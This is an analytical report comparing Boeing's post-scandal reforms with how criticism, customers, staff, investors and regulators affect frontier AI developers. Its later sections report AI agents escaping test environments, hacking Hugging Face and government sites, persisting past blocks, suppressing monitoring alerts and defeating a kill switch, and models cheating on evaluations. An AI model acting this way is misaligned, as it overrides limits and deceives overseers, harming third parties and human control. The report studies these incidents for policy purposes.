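These are the prosecutors' views, and Boeing did not adopt them when it signed the 2025 agreement. Prosecutors also did not charge it with a new fraud. Whether Boeing belongs among the repeat offenders counted earlier therefore depends on how a repeat offense is defined, as it did for PG&E's pipeline and power lines. Boeing clearly failed to fix a known weakness in the accuracy of what it told the FAA.

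### How the prosecution ended

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to its terms for choosing an independent monitor and to the limited role it gave the court. On 29 May 2025 the Justice Department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.

| Payment, $ million | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
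|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | 243.6 | 243.6 |
| Compensation for airlines | 1,770.0 | – |
| Compensation for victims' families | 500.0 | 444.5 |
| Minimum spending on Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety | – | 455.0 |
| Total | 2,513.6 | 1,143.1 |

The 2025 total is less severe than it looks because $455 million of it stays inside the company, and Boeing can count money it has spent since July 2024 toward that amount. Boeing had to pay out the remaining $688 million, a little over a quarter of the 2021 sum, although prosecutors had just found that it had broken its promises. The two fines together reach the legal maximum, so the second could not have been larger.

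The agreement lasts two years and replaced the proposed monitor with a compliance consultant. Boeing hires the consultant, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) notes that the consultant also reports to the Justice Department. Boeing's directors had to meet the victims' families. Daily Sabah's *US strikes deal letting Boeing avoid prosecution, DOJ says* reports that a lawyer for the families and two senators had urged the department to continue the case.

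Prosecutors don't normally need a judge's approval for such an agreement, but here they had already filed a charge and had to ask the court to dismiss it. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but criticised the deal (Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025)). He had little practical choice, because the department had promised not to prosecute Boeing for this conduct even if he refused.

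### What changed after 2024

While the criminal case was fading, the FAA kept control over Boeing's output. It relaxed its limits in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | FAA limits MAX production to 38 a month |
| September 2025 | FAA lets Boeing certify some new MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy, alternating with its own inspectors |
| October 2025 | FAA raises the limit to 42 a month |
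| May 2026 | FAA approves 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Boeing regains full authority to certify new MAX and 787 aircraft |
| November 2026 | Boeing puts back its target of 47 a month to early 2027 and announces job cuts |

The FAA raised the cap on 737 Max production in October 2025 but did not remove it, though press reports often say the cap was "lifted." The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* still described output as capped at 42 a month the following May. Each increase has followed an FAA review of the production lines.

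The best sign of better work in the factories comes from the FAA's comparison of its own inspections with Boeing's. The FAA had taken over the final airworthiness check for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the FAA compared eight months of checks by its own inspectors with checks by Boeing's and got similar results. This is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors are about as strict as the FAA's, but weaker evidence about defects, since both groups check the aircraft at the end of the line, where they may miss a fault hidden behind a cabin panel.

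Boeing's vice-president of quality, Hector Silva, described a change that bears more directly on the blowout. Each team used to decide for itself whether an aircraft could move down the line with work unfinished. Now engineering, operations and quality staff apply the same criteria. Boeing says this has helped to halve "travelled work", which is work finished away from its proper place on the line. HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*, a rewrite of other news reports, includes this figure but no starting date for the comparison.

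Halving travelled work would be a real change in practice, because the Justice Department accused executives of tolerating such work. But the figure is Boeing's own, based on the same kind of factory records that prosecutors had found unreliable. Airlines' counts of defects in newly delivered aircraft would be a better check, because Boeing doesn't compile them.

Boeing was still building fewer than 47 aircraft a month after the FAA had permitted that rate. The delay could mean that it now waits until its factories are ready, as Stephanie Pope, who runs its commercial aircraft division, said it would in Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). It could equally mean that the factories still can't build that many aircraft properly.

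The job cuts will remove about 2,500 people, or 5% of the commercial workforce. They are concerning because the NTSB had criticised Boeing for handling an earlier loss of experienced workers badly. The cuts may do no harm on the production line if they fall mainly on office staff, but it is unclear which jobs will go.

### Which sanction did the work?

Customers either did not or could not punish Boeing very hard. At the end of April 2026 the company had unfilled orders for more than 6,200 commercial aircraft, according to AviationPros, and a new buyer of a MAX or 787 would wait until the 2030s. Airbus is its only large rival, and an airline whose pilots and mechanics know the 737 can't switch cheaply.

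A long queue also postpones the cost of losing a customer. If an airline cancels ten aircraft due next year, Boeing can offer them to another airline further back in the queue. It then loses ten sales at the end of the queue, perhaps eight years away. At an interest rate of 8%, losing $10 million of profit in eight years is equivalent to losing about $5.4 million today, and Boeing loses nothing if new orders fill the gap.

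Chinese airlines appear to be the exception. They have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022, while Boeing went almost a decade without a large Chinese order. China was also the first country to ground the MAX, and kept it grounded until 2023. But the gap in Boeing's orders began in 2017, before either crash, and ended with an order for 200 aircraft during a visit by President Trump in May 2026. Several other governments have bought Boeing jets as part of trade deals, and such orders are better evidence of diplomatic relations than of trust in the company.

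After the crashes, Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, partly because of the pandemic. The losses did not lead it to fix the parts-removal problem, and they may even have made the factories worse, because experienced staff left during the pandemic.

Besides bad publicity and legal costs, the first scandal brought a 20-month grounding, a much harsher restriction than the later production cap of 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had to do different things to end each restriction, and in both cases it repaired what the regulator was inspecting. To end the grounding, it had to correct the software and the pilot training, which it did, but the 2024 blowout had nothing to do with either. To raise the cap, it had to satisfy the FAA that its production lines were under control.

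The 2021 agreement gave prosecutors no comparable power over the factories. It required no monitor, so prosecutors depended heavily on Boeing to report its own progress, and the charge would lapse after three years unless they found a breach. They found one only after the blowout had drawn attention to the factory floor.

The cap also reduced what factory managers gained from cutting corners. Before 2024, stopping the line to finish a job delayed deliveries, so managers were under pressure to move unfinished aircraft along. Under the cap, doing so could not raise output above 38 aircraft a month, while a record of clean work could persuade the FAA to allow 42. The higher limit lets Boeing deliver up to 48 more aircraft a year, so careful work began to earn money much sooner than it would through a better reputation.

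The argument that FAA pressure changed Boeing has some gaps. Boeing built fewer MAX aircraft than the cap of 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike that autumn, so for a while the cap did not restrict it. The blowout also led to a broad change of senior leadership, including a new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, who might have changed the factories even without a cap. Prosecutors were threatening a conviction during the same period, although the FAA kept up its pressure after they gave up the case. The 2025 agreement cites Boeing's improvements under the FAA's closer oversight, and the FAA's promise to continue that oversight, as reasons for not prosecuting.

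Publicity probably mattered most through its effect on the regulator. The NTSB found that the FAA had known of problems with parts removal for years and had accepted fixes that failed. The FAA capped Boeing's production only after a hole opened in the side of a passenger aircraft and drew worldwide press coverage. The Federal Reserve's asset cap on Wells Fargo came about in much the same way.

The FAA has now returned much of the control it took. It certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, and in October Ostrower reported in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that the larger MAX 10 was close to approval. Boeing plans to raise MAX production to 52 a month, and Ortberg has spoken of 63. He has also said Boeing can't build 57 a month at Renton with its current safety and quality processes, and the company has opened a fourth production line in Everett. The new line is a better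 sign than a promise, though Boeing had been planning it since 2023, before the blowout. Like the companies whose monitors left, Boeing will be tested as its output rises and the FAA checks fewer of its aircraft directly.

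## Through which channels can criticism hurt a frontier AI developer?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics accuse these companies of building dangerous systems too fast and of breaking their own safety promises. That criticism could drive away customers, staff or investors, or prompt a regulator to step in. Chatbot users can switch to another product in minutes, whereas Boeing's customers had almost no alternative.

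### Customers

Most safety complaints about AI concern harm to outsiders. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters loses nothing when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, break into another company's computers. Studies of polluters and of British financial firms found little or no reputational loss when the victims were outsiders, so most customers will probably stay with the developer.

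OpenAI mostly kept its customers after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI describes the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to US$10 billion in the quarter that included the attack, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers that quarter, slightly more than in the one before. OpenAI also released new models and cut its prices, so sales might have grown even faster without the attack.

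The share of businesses paying OpenAI did not fall either. The expense-management company Ramp tracks which AI products its American business customers pay for. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the share paying OpenAI edged up to 39.8% in August, the month after the attack, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* puts it at 40.6% in September.

Sales then stalled. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue, projected from current subscriptions and usage, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Axios had put the figure near $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources, but OpenAI's finance chief later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month.

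The stall in OpenAI's sales began just after the company disclosed that its agents had also gone after government websites, so the incidents may have contributed. People familiar with the company blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Their explanation is more likely, because sales had surged in September, when customers already knew about the Hugging Face incident. Total business spending on AI rose 1.65% to a new peak in October, so businesses were not giving up on AI in general (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

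Consumers can still get angry about things that do not harm them. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), it threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused, which would end Anthropic's federal contracts and stop government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) values at $200 million. The QuitGPT campaign, which had started in January, claimed 2.5 million signatures within days of the deal, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026).

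The data firm Sensor Tower measured the response. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), by its analyst Lee, covers the first days. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) report the firm's later figures.

| Measure for ChatGPT | When (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls in the US | 28 February | +295% on the day before |
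| Daily users in the US | 1 March | −2% on a week earlier |
| Uninstalls | March | +413% on a year earlier |
| Uninstalls | April | +132% on a year earlier |
| Uninstalls | By mid-year | Close to the average |

Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so a 295% jump in uninstalls, to about four times the usual number, still involves only a small share of users. Anger faded over about four months, and drivers behaved similarly after the BP spill.

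Claude gained more than these figures show. Its share of daily chatbot users in the US rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7%, but this was its fourth monthly fall in a row, so the decline began before the boycott. OpenAI's share of business customers was also falling before the boycott. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that it had slipped to 35.9% on Ramp in January. By April it was 32.3%, below Anthropic's 34.4%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp later changed its method, so these shares are not comparable with those for August and September.

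Even a successful consumer boycott would cost OpenAI little. If all 2.5 million people who signed the boycott petition had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, the company would have lost $600 million a year, or 1.2% of its annualized revenue in November. Losing a few hundred large business customers could do more damage, because Ramp finds that 1% of firms account for 80% of the business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic that it tracks.

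Government buyers also kept buying after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the models opened for government work in early August, weeks after one of them had taken part in the attack. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) describes a new federal deal on 10 September. Later that month, the government learned that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

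These incidents should hurt OpenAI more than the attack on Hugging Face did because they affected a customer. The federal deal charges agencies by how much they use, so they could punish OpenAI by using it less, without cancelling anything. A fall in federal usage would be evidence of this.

### Staff

Staff probably have more power over a developer than customers do. Job-seekers with advanced degrees avoided disgraced employers most, and AI researchers are scarce, can easily find other work and often joined for the mission. Some have resigned over safety, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would leave.

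Paying higher wages would barely hurt a developer, but losing the people who know how to build its next model would hurt much more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Suppose it paid its staff $5 billion a year, an invented figure. If a scandal forced it to pay everyone 12% more, the rise that Gadgil and Sockin found for the most educated staff, the extra $600 million would be less than 1% of the $69.8 billion.

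Employees who leave a criticized developer may move to a rival. In DesJardine and Briscoe's study, leavers tended to join firms in the same industry that had clean records, but few AI developers do. For example, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a security test in May 2026, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a similar OpenAI incident. If researchers leave one developer for another, the first is worse off, but the industry moves just as fast.

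Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make it easier for staff to leave. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. After that, a researcher with doubts about the company will be able to afford to resign. But some will leave just because they are rich, so a rise in departures that summer would be weak evidence of moral objections.

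### Investors

By December 2026, all five of these developers except OpenAI were publicly traded, either directly or through a parent company. Google's parent and Meta had been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the largest offering on record. OpenAI aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

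Anthropic's listing went well despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Advocacy groups were also suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The price later dipped below $83 but was 45% above that level in early December.

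Anthropic's new shareholders cannot change its conduct by voting. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a separate share that elects four of the seven directors.

Investors would not achieve much by selling their shares either. By Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate, a boycott by socially minded investors would add about $3.6 million a year to the cost of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised. That is about half an hour of revenue for the company, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter.

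Gantchev and colleagues' results suggest that a stock market listing might still make managers more careful by tying their wealth to a public share price. But the share price also falls when growth disappoints. On 4 December, news that OpenAI had missed a revenue target contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. OpenAI had also reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round.

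A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons may look to investors much like one that has fallen behind. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders cannot outvote the founders, either to make them break that promise or to make them keep it.

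### Regulators

At Boeing and Wells Fargo, publicity seems to have mattered most because it pushed a regulator to act. AI incidents have begun to prompt government action too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The prime minister said the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking for another way in. According to bzh.life, the government set up a group to investigate and to check whether its systems were secure enough against AI agents. The security check is meant to protect government websites and would not change how OpenAI trains its models.

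An investigation also gives a government less power than the Federal Aviation Administration had over Boeing, which could not raise production without permission. American regulators have no general power of this kind over AI models. And governments do not always push for caution, as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic shows.

### Where the comparison with older scandals is weak

The older studies start from harm that has already happened, while much of the criticism of AI developers is about disasters that may never happen. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, which was about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its offer price. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $3 billion a year on preventing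 the disaster, even though the spending would be worthwhile for everyone else.

Developers' safety promises are also mostly voluntary, so breaking one may carry no legal penalty, and a company can rewrite a promise before breaking it. Iacobucci's model suggests that breaking a costly promise would still damage a developer's reputation if other developers kept it, because customers could tell them apart, as they could when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand. If every developer broke it, customers would learn little about any of them.

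Competition may be the biggest difference. OpenAI does not yet earn the surplus that keeps a firm honest in Klein and Leffler's model. It made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its value depends on profits it hopes to make later. Its managers may reasonably fear a weak model more than a scandal, because sales grew after the Hugging Face incident and stalled after GPT-6.2. According to Ramp, businesses are finding it easier to switch between models, which would make a customer revolt over safety more damaging. For now, easier switching mostly hurts developers whose models fall behind.

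### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements, not calculations.

1. After a safety incident that harms only outsiders, the share of businesses on Ramp that pay the developer will fall by less than two percentage points over three months. Polluters and British financial firms lost little or nothing for harming outsiders, and OpenAI's share rose after the Hugging Face attack. Confidence: 85%.
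2. If an incident exposes customers' own data or systems, that share will fall by at least two points over three months. British financial firms did lose value when they had harmed customers or investors. Many businesses pay for several AI products and may cut their spending without cancelling, so this is less certain. Confidence: 55%.
3. In the year after a serious incident, a larger share of the staff who leave the developer will join a rival than in the year before. DesJardine and Briscoe found that leavers tended to stay in the same industry after a penalty. Competition for researchers could hide or imitate the effect. Confidence: 60%.
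4. Relative to the market, Anthropic's shares will fall further in the three days after it first misses analysts' revenue forecasts by 5% or more than after its first safety incident as a listed company, provided that the incident harms only outsiders. Studies of environmental violations found no clear loss beyond the expected legal costs. Confidence: 75%.
5. If a developer responds to criticism with a costly safety measure, such as outside testing before every release, it will weaken or drop the measure within two years unless a regulator or a contract requires it. Companies that had settled with American prosecutors relapsed once their monitors left. A developer might keep the measure to hold on to its researchers, which prosecuted companies had less need to do. Confidence: 65%.

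## Has criticism changed AI developers' conduct so far?

AI developers have changed some of their practices since critics began accusing them of neglecting safety, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training. It is harder to show that criticism caused these changes. The most systematic evidence comes from promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments

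Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. They gave a point for each yes supported by the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

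The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Meta (66.7%), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Some of these zeros may be harmless, since describing defences in detail helps thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models. The best average, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is misleadingly high because half the companies made no such content and passed automatically.

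Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

The study can't show whether signing changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. Its searches also went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it had done before signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 44.6%, probably because the early signers already did more safety work. Vague wording also made any effect harder to measure. The companies promised such things as "advancing privacy", with no test of success, whereas a cage-free egg pledge names a product and a year.

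### Have safety ratings moved?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has graded AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* since December 2024. It says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Outside experts read public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then award grades from 4 (an A) to 0 (an F). The scores below come from the 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and 2026 editions.

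| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

Scores rose by about half a grade after the first edition and have hardly changed since. The initial rise may not reflect better conduct, because the institute changed what it graded. In December 2024 Anthropic got a D+ for "transparency and communication", and seven months later it got an A− for "information sharing". A company can publish more in seven months, but a jump that large is probably due in part to the new category.

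Meta and xAI started with similar scores and faced the same publicity, but by July 2026 Meta's score had doubled and xAI's had fallen below its starting level. The effect of any pressure from the index therefore depends heavily on the company. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, four of the five lowest-rated companies, did not answer the questionnaire. Mistral, which came last, said the index did not suit its way of developing models.

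iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer rating, from the safety company Gray Swan, that tests the models themselves. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's two listed models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker has no earlier results, so it can't yet show whether any company has improved. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

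### Missing safety documents

In spring 2025, critics faulted Google and OpenAI for releasing models without the usual safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short report weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no separate report, saying the model was not among the most advanced.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a web page of safety test results, and Google published a longer report on Gemini. Both companies released safety documents on the same day as their next flagship models, GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so their conduct improved on the narrow complaint that these documents came late.

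Publishing the missing reports took little effort, though, and outsiders can check only that a report exists, not that the testing behind it was thorough. The institute's reviewers said in July 2025 that the leading companies had slightly improved their reports, but one reviewer complained that the reports usually failed to explain how a test related to the danger it was supposed to measure. Between then and July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's grades for sharing information fell from B to B−. Late reporting also recurred at xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August.

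### Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has caused a series of scandals. In May 2025 it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and promised to publish those instructions and review future changes. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code. Around the new year, users got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. xAI first limited image-making to paying customers, then blocked such edits of real people after regulators in several countries began investigating.

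Publishing the instructions required little sacrifice from xAI and was easy to check, but it didn't prevent the next scandal. xAI blocked the images, giving up a feature that some users wanted, only when governments were threatening to act. Anyone could test whether the block worked.

Grok's failures differed, but each suggests that xAI released or changed the chatbot without enough testing. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and it listed no progress for the company.

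### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Critics objected, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic had not done so by 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for its July edition. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, a retreat reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Because all four companies retreated, Iacobucci's model predicts little damage to any one company's reputation.

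Anthropic's overall rating barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. Reviewers credited the company with a detailed policy and a commitment to outside audits. These may be real improvements, but a grade that rises when a company drops its most demanding promise puts little pressure on the company to keep such promises.

Anthropic has since argued for other ways of slowing down. In September Amodei called on the industry to pace its development. *AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a second essay in which Amodei set out what a law should contain and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. A law would address the competitive worry behind the February change because it would also bind Anthropic's rivals. But calling for a law places little burden on a company until a legislature passes one.

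### Agents that got out

The incidents of 2026 led to much more expensive responses. In July OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the company's first pause on 18 August. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI used it to improve its test environments and monitoring.

The problem came back within weeks, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*,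 2026).

Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, describes a new central system that can stop any research model within 35 seconds. If the system breaks down, OpenAI's most advanced research models stop too.

Training agents offline has a lasting drawback, because they learn useful skills by browsing. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that OpenAI built an artificial copy of the internet to make up for some of the loss, and that Anthropic had already moved its training offline. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ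 reports* (2026). The delay was short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. If extra caution explains that model's poor reception, OpenAI lost more than a few weeks, but nobody has shown that it does.

Anthropic had a similar problem when its models broke into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, but that incident may have happened before the pause, so it doesn't show that the pause failed.

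Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but they cannot check whether training stopped or how fast the new system works. That may be changing, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. The evaluators will publish at least some of their findings. OpenAI chose them itself, as Boeing hires its own compliance consultant, so their reports will be most convincing if some of them embarrass OpenAI.

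Counting incidents won't settle whether OpenAI is getting safer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has since set up a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions, so it should find more of them. The count may also be too low, because OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

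### Criticism, or something else?

Criticism of late documents and weakened pledges led developers to improve their documentation, but they had not restored any pledges by June 2026. They made large sacrifices only after their own systems had escaped control. These incidents drew far more publicity than the documents did, so concern for reputation could explain this pattern, but so could alarm at the incidents.

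The September pause is the best case for comparing the two explanations. Condon notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, which suggests that embarrassment prompted it. OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September, which the company's monitoring had caught before any outsider exposed it. If that is right, OpenAI would probably have stopped without any press coverage. However, this explanation is more flattering to OpenAI, which wrote the report.

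Developers also have a security reason to act. An agent that can leave a test environment might also reach the company's code and model weights, so OpenAI would want to contain its agents even if the public never heard about an escape. This motive explains the offline training and the shutdown system better than it explains the published reports, which do not help contain agents.

New laws are a serious alternative explanation for the safety documents. According to the institute, five developers published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. European duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new frontier models. A developer that now publishes on time may be doing so because the law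 requires it.

Official investigations came too late to explain some of the steps. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, weeks after both pauses, though managers may have expected a lawsuit long before then. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had found. The federal government was discouraging restraint, since President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

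Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the suit also seeks $2,500 for each violation. At one violation per incident, fines for 80 incidents would total $200,000, less than three minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A court that counted violations differently could reach a far larger sum, but an order requiring secure test environments would probably matter more than the fines.

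The outside evaluators are the clearest case of mixed motives. OpenAI says the evaluators support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on 12 September to match a similar commitment by Anthropic, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Rivalry over which company looked more responsible may have led to that promise.

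### The five predictions so far

Nothing in the record to early December 2026 contradicts the previous section's five predictions, but most of them have not yet been properly tested.

| Prediction | Record so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. After harm to outsiders, the developer's share of business customers falls by less than two points | OpenAI's share on Ramp rose in the two months after the Hugging Face attack | Supported, weakly |
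| 2. After exposure of customers' own data or systems, it falls by at least two points | The incidents described here hit outsiders and government sites | Cannot yet test |
| 3. More of the leavers join rivals in the year after an incident | The year after the Hugging Face attack ends in July 2027 | Cannot yet test |
| 4. Anthropic's shares fall further on a revenue miss than on a safety incident | Anthropic has been listed only since 19 November | Cannot yet test |
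| 5. Developers drop costly voluntary safety measures within two years | OpenAI began training offline in October 2026 | Cannot yet test |

The Hugging Face figures are weak support for the first prediction because the prediction was partly based on them. An incident after December 2026 would be a fairer test.

The government incidents seem to be a weak test of the second prediction, even though federal agencies are OpenAI's customers. Ramp tracks businesses, not agencies, and the incidents may have exposed very little. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had reached no non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases.

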